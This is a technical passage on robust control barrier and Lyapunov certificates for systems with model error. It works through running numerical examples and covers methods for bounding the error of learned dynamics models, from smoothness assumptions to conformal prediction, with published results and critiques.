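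If the real slope is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the error is 0.4x, which stays below the tolerance of 0.5 throughout the interval. The certificate covers this system, and its closed loop x' = -0.1x stays in the safe set. If the real slope is 1.2, the error reaches 0.7 and the closed loop x' = 0.2x leaves the safe set. The condition can also reject a safe system. With a real slope of -3, the error reaches 3.5, but the closed loop x' = -4x is safer than the model's.

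A verifier can check the robust condition the same way as the ordinary one, except that it also needs an upper bound on |∇h|. This bound can come from the linear enclosures of the gradient that verifiers already compute for barrier functions.

### The Lyapunov condition

An error can raise V by at most ε|∇V(x)| per unit of time, so the robust decrease condition is

∇V(x) · f_hat(x, π(x)) + ε|∇V(x)| < 0.

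With V = x² the left side is -x² + 2ε|x|, which is negative only where |x| > 2ε. For ε = 0.1 the proof shows only that the state comes arbitrarily close to the interval between -0.2 and 0.2. The interval cannot be smaller, because a constant error of 0.1 makes the state settle at 0.2.

A constant ε therefore never proves convergence to the target itself, because the decrease in V shrinks faster than the gradient of V near the target. An error bound that also shrinks towards the target can prove convergence. If the error is at most c|x| and c is below 0.5, the left side is at most (2c - 1)x², which is negative everywhere except at the target. An unknown slope between 0.1 and 0.9 gives such a bound, with c = 0.4. A fitted network gives one only if its error at the target is zero.

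### Errors that grow with the input

In a safety filter, the input u is still to be chosen. With p and q as before, the robust condition is

p(x) · u + q(x) - ε|∇h(x)| ≥ 0.

The new term does not contain u, so the problem remains a quadratic program. In the running example, the term lowers the cap on the input by ε. At x = 0.8 with ε = 0.3, the cap falls from -0.175 to -0.475.

A fixed ε can bound errors in the drift, but the effect of an error in g_hat grows with u. Das, Wei and Burdick (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation*, give the example of a car with adaptive cruise control and the wrong mass in its model. Their barrier function h is the distance to the car ahead minus the follower's speed times a fixed time gap. Suppose the gap is 1.8 seconds and the car weighs 1,200 kg, but the model uses 1,500 kg. At a driving force of 3,000 newtons, the car accelerates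 by 0.5 m/s² more than the model predicts, so h falls 0.9 metres per second faster than the filter calculates. A car heavier than its model brakes more weakly than predicted.

Suppose that the error is at most ε_f + ε_g|u|. The robust condition is then

p · u + q - ε_f|∇h| ≥ ε_g|∇h||u|.

With one input, |u| is the larger of u and -u, so the condition splits into two linear ones and the filter only has to solve a quadratic program. With several inputs, |u| is the square root of a sum of squares, so the condition is no longer linear. The inputs that satisfy it form a convex set with a curved boundary, and the filter has to solve a second-order cone program. Solvers find the true optimum because these programs are convex, but solving them usually takes more computation than solving quadratic programs.

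An input u can improve the condition by at most |p||u|, while model error can worsen it by up to ε_g|∇h||u|. If |p| is larger than ε_g|∇h|, a strong enough input always satisfies the condition. If it is smaller, any nonzero input could do more harm than good, so the best choice is zero. In the running example, input stops helping at ε_g = 1, where the real input coefficient could be 0. At ε_g = 0.5, the filter has to apply -1 at the boundary, twice the correction for an exact model. That is enough for the system with an input coefficient of 0.5, which left the safe set under the ordinary filter.

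### Sector bounds

Often g has the right direction but the actuator has the wrong strength, as when a sagging battery weakens every motor. Buch, Liao and Seiler (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties*, describe this by a sector. The command is u, the machine receives v, and for a single input the graph of v against u lies somewhere between two straight lines with slopes k_min and k_max. The relation may be curved and may change with time. They rewrite it as

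v = ½(k_min + k_max)(u + w), with |w| ≤ σ|u| and σ = (k_max - k_min)/(k_max + k_min).

The average strength goes into the model, and w is the remaining error. In the worst case, w points against p with length σ|u|, and the condition becomes

p · u + q ≥ σ|p||u|,

where p now contains the average strength. This is again a second-order cone program, and it turns into the ordinary quadratic program when σ is zero. The uncertainty is multiplied by |p| here instead of |∇h|. Since σ is below 1, more input always helps wherever p is not zero, which a general error in g does not guarantee.

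Suppose the actuator in the running example delivers between half and all of each command. Then σ is 1/3, the average strength is 0.75, and p is -1.5 at the boundary. The condition requires an input of -1 or lower, which cancels the drift of 0.5 even when the actuator delivers only half of that input.

The safety theorem of Buch and colleagues applies only to controllers that are Lipschitz continuous in the state. They prove that filters with a single input have this property, but only conjecture it for filters with several inputs. The guarantee for several inputs therefore assumes that the solver's output is Lipschitz continuous in the state.

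### Uncertain parameters

When only parameters such as mass or friction are unknown, a ball around the model includes many systems that no parameter values could produce. In the cruise-control example, only the equation for the follower's speed is uncertain, since the distance changes at exactly the difference between the two speeds. A ball allows errors in the distance equation too.

*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) assumes that the unknown parameters enter the dynamics linearly and that each one lies between known limits, so their possible values form a box. The rate of h then contains a term c(x, u) · θ, where θ is the list of parameters and c is known. For a given input, this term is smallest at a corner of the box, so the condition on the rate of h holds throughout the box if it holds at every corner. A filter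 could check every corner, but with ten parameters the box has 1,024 corners, compared with only 20 sides.

Duality in linear programming reduces the problem to the sides. Write the box as Aθ ≤ b, with one row for each side. Take any list μ of numbers that are zero or negative and satisfy μ · A = c. Then

c · θ = μ · Aθ ≥ μ · b

for every θ in the box, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. So each such μ gives a guaranteed lower bound on the unknown term, and the duality theorem states that the best μ gives exactly the value at the worst corner. The filter makes μ a further unknown, next to u, and the solver finds both. All constraints are linear in u and μ, so the result is a quadratic program, even when the uncertainty affects g.

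Suppose the slope θ in the running example lies between 0.2 and 0.8. At x = 1, the rate of h is -2θ - 2u, so c = -2. The constraints on θ are θ ≤ 0.8 and -θ ≤ -0.2, and μ has to satisfy μ₁ - μ₂ = -2. The choice (-2, 0) gives a lower bound of -1.6 on -2θ, so the filter requires u ≤ -0.8, which is exactly the condition for a slope of 0.8. The choice (-3, -1) is also allowed, but its weaker bound of -2.2 would require a larger correction, so the solver picks the first.

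Cohen and colleagues argue that this description suits robots, whose equations are well known, better than one that assumes nothing about the form of the error. It suits a neural model less well, because the hidden-layer weights enter nonlinearly. If those layers are frozen, a drift network is linear in its last-layer weights, and the method can treat those weights as the uncertain parameters.

| Known limit on the error | What the condition subtracts from the model's rate of h | Filter's program |
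|---|---|---|
| length at most ε | ε times the length of ∇h | quadratic |
| length at most ε_f, plus ε_g times the length of u | that limit times the length of ∇h | second-order cone; quadratic for one input |
| actuator strength between k_min and k_max | σ times the lengths of p and u | second-order cone; quadratic for one input |
| parameters in a box | the loss at the worst corner, found through μ | quadratic, with two extra unknowns per parameter |

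### When no input satisfies the condition

Each of these programs may have no solution. Suppose the actuator in the running example delivers up to 1 in either direction. At the boundary, the filter needs an input of -0.5 - ε or lower, which the actuator cannot provide when ε is above 0.5. Cohen and colleagues assume that a suitable input exists at every state, and Buch and colleagues assume that the limits on the input are not too tight. For a learned h, a verifier has to prove that a suitable input exists throughout the region before the machine runs.

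If the program has no solution, no single input is safe for every system in the uncertainty set. Some input may still be safe for the real system, but the theorem gives no guarantee from that state onwards, and the filter still has to send an input to the motors. One option is to allow a violation of the condition and penalise it, as in the racing-car filter. A brief violation may do no harm while h is well above zero, but at the boundary it can let the state leave the safe set.

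Zhao and colleagues point out a danger with Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty. Far from the data, that uncertainty can be so large that the program has no solution, so the filter may fail when the machine enters unfamiliar states.

### Certificates trained for a range of parameters

Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, train a single network V to prove both safety and convergence. V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and it is at most c on the states designated safe and above c on the unsafe ones. Some input must also make V fall at a rate of at least λV. Under such inputs, a trajectory that starts with V ≤ c never reaches an unsafe state.

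One way to make the certificate V robust is to choose a few parameter values, called scenarios, and require a single input that satisfies the decrease condition in all of them. Because the condition is linear in the parameters, that input also satisfies it for every weighted average of the scenarios. For a quadrotor with a mass m between 1 and 1.5 kg, the dynamics depend on 1/m, so 1/m is the parameter and the two scenarios are the lightest and heaviest masses. At run time, the filter solves a quadratic program with one constraint per scenario.

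Training needs a specific input at every sampled state, so a second network proposes one. This input mainly serves to show that the filter's program has a solution, and the filter does not use it after training. The loss gives weight only to states where the program would have to violate its constraints.

The simulations compared the filter with robust model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead under bounded disturbances and replans at every step. The parameters varied at random within their ranges. The table gives the results for MPC with steps of 0.1 seconds.

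| Task | State variables | Safe runs, learned / MPC | Average distance from goal, learned / MPC | Computing time per step, learned / MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor near the ground | 9 | 100% / 100% | 0.46 / 0.10 | 10 / 316 ms |
| Drone with learned ground effect | 6 | 100% / 100% | 0.13 / 0.21 | 13 / 247 ms |
| Segway ducking under an obstacle | 4 | 100% / 21% | 0.04 / 1.40 | 4 / 215 ms |
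| Satellite rendezvous | 4 | 100% / 39% | 0.14 / 6.38 | 8 / 187 ms |
| Planar quadrotor among obstacles | 6 | 83% / 53% reached the goal without collision | not given | 19 / 277 ms |

MPC could not compute each step in real time, so Dawson and colleagues slowed the simulation down for it. MPC planned with a linear approximation of the dynamics, which worked well for the first quadrotor but poorly for the Segway.

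Under the learned method, the drone settles a small distance from the goal, for a reason that more training cannot remove. A 1 kg quadrotor needs 9.8 newtons of thrust to hover and a 1.5 kg one needs 14.7, so no single thrust holds both at the goal. The robust condition therefore has no solution near the goal, as with the constant ε above.

The drone example in the second row comes closest to a certificate for learned dynamics, since its model includes a four-layer network for the air cushion near the ground. The certificate is robust only to variation in the drone's mass, between 1.47 and 2.0. The training and the filter treat the network's force as exact, so the certificate has no margin for errors in the network.

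These certificates are also unproven. Dawson and colleagues trained on sampled states, then checked the decrease condition on fine grids in two-dimensional slices of the state space. They found small violations, at most 0.0002 for the first quadrotor and 0.02 for one of two car models. They cite a theory of "almost Lyapunov functions", under which sparse violations cause only temporary overshoots, but concede that good simulations do not replace rigorous verification. On most tasks, the filter could also violate its constraints at a penalty.

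### Certificates with a proven tolerance

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) supply the proof missing there, for smaller systems, in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*. They work in discrete time, where ε bounds the distance between the predicted next state and the real one. Their V must fall by at least a margin m at every step until the state reaches the goal, wherever the real next state lies within ε of the prediction. V is again low at the starting states and high at the unsafe ones, so it also proves safety.

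An ordinary certificate for the model can also cover nearby systems. If L is a Lipschitz constant of V, an error of ε in the next state raises V by at most Lε. So if V falls by at least m at every step of the model, it also falls at every step of any system whose next state differs from the model's by less than m/L. With m = 0.01 and L = 2, the tolerance is 0.005. A smaller L increases this tolerance unless m shrinks by at least the same factor.

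Wang and colleagues compare three ways to train for this. The first searches for the worst next state by gradient ascent on V and trains on it. The second adds Lε to the value of V at the predicted state. The third leaves the decrease condition unchanged and penalises the network when the product of its layers' largest stretching factors, an upper bound on L, exceeds a target. All three use the counterexample loop with the verifier Marabou. After training, Wang and colleagues search for the largest ε for which Marabou can prove the certificate.

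| Training | Proven ε, pendulum | Proven ε, docking | Success at ε = 0.01, pendulum | Success at ε = 0.05, docking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0094 | 39% | 34% |
| worst next state | 0.0078 | 0.0131 | 89% | 17% |
| with Lε added | 0.0033 | 0.0156 | 69% | 86% |
| limit on L | 0.0084 | 0.0172 | 70% | 83% |

Limiting L made the proven tolerance 5.6 times as large on the pendulum, which has two state variables, and 1.8 times as large on the spacecraft docking task, which has four. Lowering the limit generally increased the tolerance until training no longer converged. The success rates come from simulations in which an adversary chose the perturbation that raised V the most. Training on the worst next state did best on the pendulum but fell below ordinary training on docking, at perturbations far larger than those it had trained on.

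Under random perturbations of up to 0.05, every controller in the study, including the ordinary ones, succeeded in all runs. The error of a learned model falls between the perturbations used in these two tests. It is the same every time the system returns to a state, so it does not average out as noise does, but it is not chosen to point in the worst direction.

Wang and colleagues describe their method as robust to perturbations of the state and list perturbations of the dynamics as future work. But if a model has a proven limit on its one-step error, that error can be treated as a perturbation of the state, because the theorem lets the perturbation differ at every step. The tolerances are small, however. At steps of 0.05 seconds, a tolerance of 0.0084 corresponds to an error of about 0.17 in the rate of change.

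### Letting the safe set grow

Instead of requiring a margin, an engineer can keep the ordinary condition and calculate how far the state can stray. Suppose that the model satisfies the barrier condition with α(h) = γh, also somewhat outside the safe set, and that |∇h| is at most G. The real system then satisfies

h' ≥ -γh - εG = -γ(h + εG/γ).

This is the ordinary barrier condition for the function h + εG/γ, which has the same rate of change as h. The slightly larger set where h ≥ -εG/γ is therefore forward invariant for the real system. Kolathaya and Ames studied this property, called input-to-state safety, in 2018 for input disturbances. The 2020 analysis of the Segway experiments follows the same idea.

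In the running example, if the driver keeps pushing outwards and the real drift exceeds the model's by 0.1, the ordinary filter stops the state at 1.105 instead of 1 when γ = 1, and at 1.01 when γ = 10. But the larger γ also lets the state approach the boundary ten times as fast, at up to 2.25 instead of 0.225 when x = 0.8, and a delay in the controller does more harm at that speed.

The filter does not need to know ε, which appears only in the analysis. A small error produces a small violation, but a robust filter with too small an ε has no such guarantee without the same analysis. Zhao and colleagues object that safety constraints often have to hold strictly. For example, even a small violation can mean that a car hits the one ahead.

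The engineer can meet this objection by giving the filter a smaller set to protect. With h = 0.8 - x², γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the enlarged set is the interval from -1 to 1. At x = 1 this filter commands -0.6, the same as the robust filter for h = 1 - x², so both approaches require the same actuator strength. They differ in what happens when ε is wrong and in who has to know ε.

### What a larger ε costs

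When the input is limited, the certified set shrinks as ε grows. In the running example, with an actuator limited to 0.4, the safe interval ends at 0.8. An unknown push of up to ε moves that endpoint to 0.8 - 2ε, which is 0.6 for ε = 0.1 and 0.2 for ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.4 only the point zero remains, and for larger ε there is no safe set.

This loss is unavoidable for the given ε, because beyond 0.8 - 2ε the worst push overcomes the strongest input. The remaining interval is the maximal robust safe set, the largest set in which some controller can keep the system whatever the error is. A poorly chosen h makes the safe set smaller still. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a barrier function trained by reinforcement learning against an adversary that controls the disturbance. On a pendulum with inputs of up to 20 and disturbances of up to 2,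 its safe set nearly matched the maximal one and was much larger than those of two barrier functions derived by hand. The same method kept a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables safe while it walked.

Loose proofs also shrink the certified set. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) studies a pendulum with a disturbance added to its torque. The baseline encloses the network's nonlinear functions in quadratic constraints. Checking the same controller and certificate with alpha-beta-CROWN gave a region 51 times as large, and training the certificate raised this to 67.5 times, so most of the improvement came from the verifier rather than from robust training. In another experiment, the better check alone enlarged the region by a factor of 7.6.

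A single ε has to cover the largest error anywhere in the region, so the filter is as cautious where the model is accurate as where it is least accurate. Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the error while the machine runs. They simulate the model alongside the machine, compare the two states at short intervals T, and compute the average error over each interval from the gap that has built up since the last comparison. The filter adds this estimate to the model, so its margin only has to cover the error of the estimate, which replaces ε in the condition.

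The margin shrinks in proportion to T. In their cruise-control simulation, it was 2.98 for T = 10 milliseconds and 0.298 for 1 millisecond. With T at 1 millisecond, the filter performed almost as well as one given the true disturbance. A filter that ignored the disturbance sometimes let h fall below zero. One that used the worst-case ε stayed safe but needlessly slowed down and kept a much longer distance.

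The method needs known bounds on how fast the error changes with time and state, and Zhao and colleagues doubled their bounds to be cautious. It also relies on exact measurements. The estimate is roughly the gap divided by T, so when T is 1 millisecond, an error of 0.001 m/s in the measured speed shifts the estimated acceleration by about 1 m/s², three times the margin. The proof does not account for measurement error, and sensor noise on a real car would limit how small T can usefully be.

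Das and colleagues use a continuous estimator that also handles errors depending on the input. In one dimension, if the error is at most D and changes at a rate of at most R, their bound on the estimation error after time t is

(D - R/λ)e^(-λt) + R/λ,

where the engineer chooses the gain λ. For D = 0.5, R = 0.5 and λ = 20, the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.028 within a quarter of a second and settles at 0.025. A higher gain lowers it further but multiplies any noise in the measured state by λ.

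Cohen and colleagues instead shrink the box of parameters during operation by discarding values that contradict the recorded inputs and states. Their algorithm integrates the data over short intervals to avoid differentiating noisy measurements. It never discards the true parameter values, so the filter remains safe throughout learning and becomes less conservative as the box shrinks.

*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) handles errors with no known form by adding a margin to an online neural residual. The group's earlier drone experiments used the same kind of residual without a margin. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives an error bound from recent prediction errors, sets the margin. The filter is conservative when the residual's recent predictions have been poor and becomes less so as more data arrive. The safety guarantee holds with a stated probability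 and requires the model error and the trajectory to be sufficiently smooth.

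## Bounding the error of a learned dynamics model

The robust conditions assume that the error bound ε is known. After training, an engineer usually has only an average error on test data, which can be small even when the error is large in small parts of the region. Suppose that the real closed loop in the running example follows the model, x' = -0.5x, except in a band of width 0.01 around x = 0.5, and that in the middle of the band the real rate of change is 0.3 higher than the model's. The band covers 0.5% of the interval from -1 to 1, so the mean squared error is below 0.00045, and a test set of 100 random states has a 61% chance of containing no state from the band. But in the middle of the band the model's state moves inwards at a speed of only 0.25, so the error of 0.3 is enough to stop the real state inside the band, and no trajectory that starts to the right of the band reaches the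 target.

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, studied a trained network that predicts 50 successive states of a system with two state variables from its starting state. The network's mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. They tried to prove that no error exceeds 0.1. The proof succeeded on 99.03% of the region, but two starting states near a corner gave 29 predicted values with larger errors. They note that training data often underrepresent the corners.

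As with the certificate conditions, more samples only make the gaps narrower, so every error bound also needs an assumption about the real system.

| Assumption | What the engineer needs | Where the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| f changes no faster than a known rate | dense samples without noise | at every state and input in the region |
| the equations of f are correct | a verifier that compares them with the network | at every state in the region |
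| f is a weighted sum of terms on a known list | a few exact measurements | at every state, with an error of zero |
| future errors resemble recent ones | recent prediction errors | at the next sample, with a stated probability |

### Smooth dynamics and dense data

Zhou and colleagues assume a known Lipschitz constant K_f for the real system, which limits how narrow a band of large errors can be. In the band above, the error rises by 0.3 within a distance of 0.005, a slope of 60, so a K_f of 5 would rule it out.

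Their model network has one hidden layer of 100 to 200 neurons and takes the state and input together, so it is not control-affine. They sample states and inputs uniformly and independently of each other, which keeps the effect of the input from being confounded with the drift, as it is in data recorded from a running controller.

To bound the model error at a pair (x, u), take the nearest sample, which is at most the covering radius ρ away. Three changes add up:

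- Between (x, u) and the sample, f changes by at most K_f ρ.
- At the sample, the model differs from f by at most e, the largest error at any sample.
- Between the sample and (x, u), the model changes by at most K_model ρ, where K_model is the network's own Lipschitz constant.

The error bound is therefore

ε = (K_f + K_model)ρ + e.

The samples that determine e and ρ can differ from the training samples. Zhou and colleagues train the network on one set and evaluate it on a much larger one, which lowers ρ without slowing training.

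The bound enters the counterexample loop through a margin β. If M is an upper limit on the length of ∇V in the region, it is enough that V falls along the model at a rate of at least β, for some β greater than Mε. The full procedure is:

1. Train the model network, and compute K_model with LipSDP, a tool that bounds the Lipschitz constants of neural networks.
2. Guess β, and start the controller from LQR. The controller has the form u = C tanh(kx + b), where C is the actuator limit.
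3. Train V and the controller on the model's dynamics. The loss is that of Chang and colleagues with an added penalty on the length of ∇V, because a steep V needs a large β.
4. Recompute β from the current V.
5. Ask dReal for a state outside a small ball around the target where V is not positive or falls more slowly than β. If there is one, add it to the samples and return to step 3.

The published numbers for two systems satisfy the inequality, though barely.

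| Quantity | Unicycle following a path | Inverted pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K_f | 45 | 33.2 |
| K_model | 108 | 633.8 |
| ρ | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| e | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| ε, from the formula | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| M | 4.43 | 0.51 |
| Mε | 0.0988 | 0.0196 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.02 |

For the unicycle, (45 + 108) × 0.0001 + 0.007 is 0.0223, and multiplying by 4.43 gives 0.0988, about 1% below β. For the pendulum, K_model alone accounts for 83% of ε. Zhou and colleagues prove that a network can approximate f as closely as desired while keeping its Lipschitz constant close to that of f, so either training did not find such a network here or LipSDP's bound is loose. If K_model were 33, the same ε would allow a ρ ten times as large.

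### What the smoothness bound takes for granted

Although the method is meant for unknown systems, K_f comes from the equations in both experiments. The pendulum's angular acceleration has a slope of at most 19.6 in the angle, 2.7 in the angular velocity and 26.7 in the torque. The vector of these three bounds has length 33.2, which is the K_f in the table. Without equations, an engineer would have to derive K_f from physical limits, because the steepest slope between two recorded samples is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

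Zhou and colleagues also rely on the known linear approximation of f at the target to handle the ball that dReal leaves out. This approximation yields a quadratic Lyapunov function that proves convergence from some neighbourhood of the target, and they assume the ball lies inside this neighbourhood. The neighbourhood's size depends on how quickly f departs from its linear approximation, so it cannot be determined from the approximation alone. Training also changes the controller's gains, so the engineer has to check the quadratic function for the new gains.

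The size of the ball is ambiguous. Its parameter is 0.1 for the unicycle and 0.4 for the pendulum. This parameter is a radius in the theorem, but the formula for dReal compares it with the squared distance from the target, which would make the radii 0.32 and 0.63. The verified regions have radii of 0.8 and 4.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no noise, because the data come from the differential equations. If each measured rate of change could be off by n, ε would grow by n. For the unicycle, an n of 0.0003 would already be too large for the published β.

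All three certificates in the paper were valid when tested on the true equations after training. This is stronger evidence for the certificates than for the bound, since a certificate can be valid for the real system even if ε is too small.

### How many samples a covering radius takes

In a cubic grid with spacing s, the centre of each cell is s√d/2 away from the nearest point. To reach a covering radius ρ in a box with sides of length 1 in d dimensions, the grid therefore needs about

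(√d / 2ρ)^d

points. For ρ = 0.0001 that is 5 × 10⁷ points in two dimensions, 6.5 × 10¹¹ in three and 3 × 10²⁴ in six. Inputs count as dimensions too, so d is 3 for both the unicycle and the pendulum. Random samples need more points than a grid because they leave gaps.

Zhou and colleagues give a sample count only for the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables and no input. They used 9 million points on a 3 × 3 square. On a regular grid, neighbouring points would be 0.001 apart and ρ would be 0.0007.

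For the unicycle, a grid with the reported ρ is much larger. The verified states form a disc of radius 0.8 and the inputs range from -5 to 5, so the grid would have about 1.3 × 10¹³ points. A simulator that evaluates the equations a billion times a second could produce them in under four hours, but a machine that records 100 samples a second would take more than 4,000 years. For the pendulum, whose region is larger and whose ρ is half as large, the grid would have about 10¹⁶ points.

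An engineer can reduce the number of measurements by covering only the inputs that the finished controller chooses. The pairs (x, π(x)) form a surface in the three-dimensional space, and for the unicycle a grid on that surface needs fewer than a billion points. But the controller changes in every round of training, so the measurements have to be taken after the last round, and if the resulting ε is too large, training has to start again. A smaller region or a V that falls faster also reduces the number of measurements. Even with these changes, the number still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A model that is stable by design needs a similar bound before its stability carries over to the real system.

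### Known equations

If the equations are known, a verifier can compare them with the network directly, so the proof needs no samples. Replacing known equations with a ReLU network can still be useful because many verification tools handle only piecewise linear functions.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, call a network N a neural abstraction of f if |f(x) - N(x)| ≤ ε at every state of the region. Every trajectory of f that stays in the region is then also a trajectory of

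x' = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε,

because one can take d to be the difference between f and N along the trajectory. If no trajectory of this second system reaches an unsafe state, no trajectory of f does either. The converse can fail, since the second system also has trajectories that f does not have. If the equations themselves are right only up to an error δ, the network has to stay within ε - δ of them.

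Training uses a counterexample loop, in which the learner fits the network to sampled values of f and an SMT solver looks for a state where the error exceeds ε. Once the bound holds, the tool SpaceEx computes which states the piecewise linear system can reach.

The proof does not require f to have a Lipschitz constant. In the system x' = y, y' = √x, the slope of √x grows without limit near x = 0, so K_f would be infinite and Zhou and colleagues' formula would give no bound. The network's error can still be small at every state, and the SMT solver can prove that it is. Abate and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as Flow*, an established tool for nonlinear systems, on models with a Lipschitz constant. They also report that it works on models without one, which Flow* cannot handle.

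As with certificates, the SMT solver limits the size of the network. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid nonlinear SMT solving by replacing f with local approximations. They divide the region into boxes and, on each box, compute the tangent of f at the centre and an interval guaranteed to contain the difference between f and that tangent. The verifier Marabou can then check whether the network can differ from f by more than ε, because the problem contains only linear terms and ReLU neurons.

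On a small box, sin θ stays close to its tangent at the centre. If the box extends 0.1 on either side, the two differ by at most 0.005, whereas using only the sine's Lipschitz constant of 1 gives a bound of 0.1 on its change from the centre. Halving the box's width reduces the tangent bound to a quarter and the Lipschitz bound to a half.

If Marabou returns a state whose true error is below ε, the tangent was too crude, and the algorithm splits the box along the variable that contributes most to the tangent's error. The algorithm treats each output separately, so an output that depends linearly on the state needs no splitting. The training loss includes both the average and the largest error in each batch, which reportedly greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

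They compared the method with dReal on ten systems. The table shows five of them, each with a network of three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

| System | Variables | Proven ε | Time with tangents | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.6 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 49 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69 s | over 1 hour |
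| Spacecraft with low thrust | 7 | not given | 95 s | over 1 hour |

The spacecraft has seven variables, of which five are state variables and two are inputs. A proven ε can still be too large to use. For example, with an ε of 0.25 for the oscillator, a certificate must have a margin that covers errors of that size everywhere.

When the proof fails, the method still shows where the network is accurate. In the trajectory example from the start of this section, an engineer could keep the system out of the uncertified corner, train on more data there, or allow a larger ε only in that corner's boxes. An SMT solver would have returned a single counterexample, with no information about the other 99% of the region.

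A learned model's error can also be bounded relative to another network instead of known equations. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters on trajectories of the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, and then trained a network with 67,000 parameters to imitate it. They proved that the two networks never differ by more than 0.6 on the region, which took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. The proof only bounds the difference between the networks, so a certificate for the Lorenz system that uses the small network would also need a bound on the large network's error.

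The same method can work with measurements in place of equations. If K_f is known and someone has measured f at the centre of each box, then f at any point in the box differs from the measured value by at most K_f times the distance to the centre. Mathiesen and colleagues include this construction as a conservative option. It would replace the constant K_model in the bound of Zhou and colleagues with the network's actual variation on each box. For the pendulum, where K_model was 19 times K_f, the improvement could be large, but the number of measurements would still grow exponentially with the dimension.

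### A known list of terms

A stronger assumption about the form of f can make dense data unnecessary. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the next state is a weighted sum of terms on a known list, such as x₁, x₁x₂ or sin x₁, with only the weights unknown.

Suppose the list of candidate terms for a system with one state variable consists of x and x³, so the model is x_next = ax + bx³. The state moves from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.81855. The two transitions give the equations a + b = 0.9 and 0.9a + 0.729b = 0.81855, whose only solution is a = 0.95 and b = -0.05. If the list includes every term in the true dynamics and the measurements are exact, the model has no error at any state, including states far from the data.

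Let the columns of S contain the values of all the model's terms at successive states of one trajectory, and let the columns of X_next contain the states that follow. Then X_next = AS, where A holds the unknown weights. If the rows of S are linearly independent, some matrix Q satisfies SQ = I, so A = X_next Q. With N terms, this requires at least N transitions. The idea extends a 2005 result by Jan Willems and co-authors, who showed that a single sufficiently varied trajectory determines a linear system.

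When ε is zero, the verifier can treat the fitted model as the real system, so it can check certificates that span several steps without accumulating model errors. In discrete time, an ordinary barrier certificate B never increases from one step to the next. A k-inductive certificate may increase by up to a fixed amount r in each step, as long as its value after k steps is no higher than before. It is at most zero on the starting states, so it never exceeds (k - 1)r on trajectories from those states, and its value on unsafe states must be above that bound.

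Wooding and colleagues train B with the counterexample loop and test it on three systems with two state variables each. The allowed increase r is 0.1 in all three.

| System | Terms on the list | Length of trajectory | k | Hidden neurons in B | Solver | Valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with exponentials and squared sines | 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | dReal | after one retraining |
| polynomial | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Z3 | in round 7 |
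| pendulum with a controller | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 | dReal | in round 8 |

For the pendulum, a caption in the paper lists one retraining instead of eight rounds. In each case, the solver also showed that the finished B violates the ordinary condition with k = 1. Another function might still satisfy it, so these checks do not prove that the relaxation was necessary. Wooding and colleagues also report that the relaxed certificates generally took fewer rounds to find.

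All five terms on the polynomial list appear in the real equations, and each of the other two lists has only one extra term, e^(-x₂) in the first case and cos x₁ for the pendulum. For a physical system with friction, airflow or flexible parts, someone would have to write a complete list without knowing the equations. If a term is missing, the model is wrong, but with so few transitions it may still fit the data perfectly. In the example with x and x³, two transitions determine the two weights whatever the real system is, so the data can't show that a term is missing. Extra transitions would provide a test.

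The method is also sensitive to noise. If the second measurement in the example is 0.81955 instead of 0.81855, the solution becomes a = 0.956 and b = -0.056. The prediction at x = 2 is then off by 0.035, 35 times the measurement error. Wooding and colleagues assume noise-free data and refer to existing methods for noisy data and for neglected terms of known size, both of which reintroduce a nonzero ε.

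The proofs in the case studies also assume that trajectories never leave the square from -2 to 2 in each variable, and the solver checks the conditions only there. With the equations as printed, however, the recorded trajectories of the polynomial system and the pendulum leave the square in their first step. The pendulum's angular velocity, for example, goes from -1.5 to about -2.9. The certificate therefore proves safety only until the state leaves the square, and a trajectory that later re-entered it could in principle reach the unsafe set.

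### Intervals from recent errors

In their simplest form, statistical methods require neither a Lipschitz constant nor a list of terms. *Neural Barriers*, for example, uses conformal prediction to set the drone filter's margin for errors in the learned residual.

Suppose the next error and the last nine are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. Then the next error is larger than all the others with probability at most 10%, so the largest of the nine bounds it from above with probability at least 90%. This bound requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

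Errors in flight are not exchangeable, because successive samples resemble each other and the wind changes. Pan and colleagues therefore give recent errors more weight. They also calculate the margin from data collected after the current network was trained, because errors on the training data would be too small. Rina Foygel Barber and her co-authors developed the weighting method, but the probability they guarantee is lower than the target by a term that grows with the drift in the data. The formulas in *Neural Barriers* omit this term.

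The stated probability applies to the error at one new sample, not to all states in the region or all moments of a flight. Forward invariance requires the barrier condition to hold throughout. The filter runs 100 times a second, so at the 90% level used in the drone experiments, the error may exceed the margin in 10 steps per second on average, and at the 60% level used in the simulations, in 40. Pan and colleagues nevertheless describe the controller as safe at all times with the stated probability.

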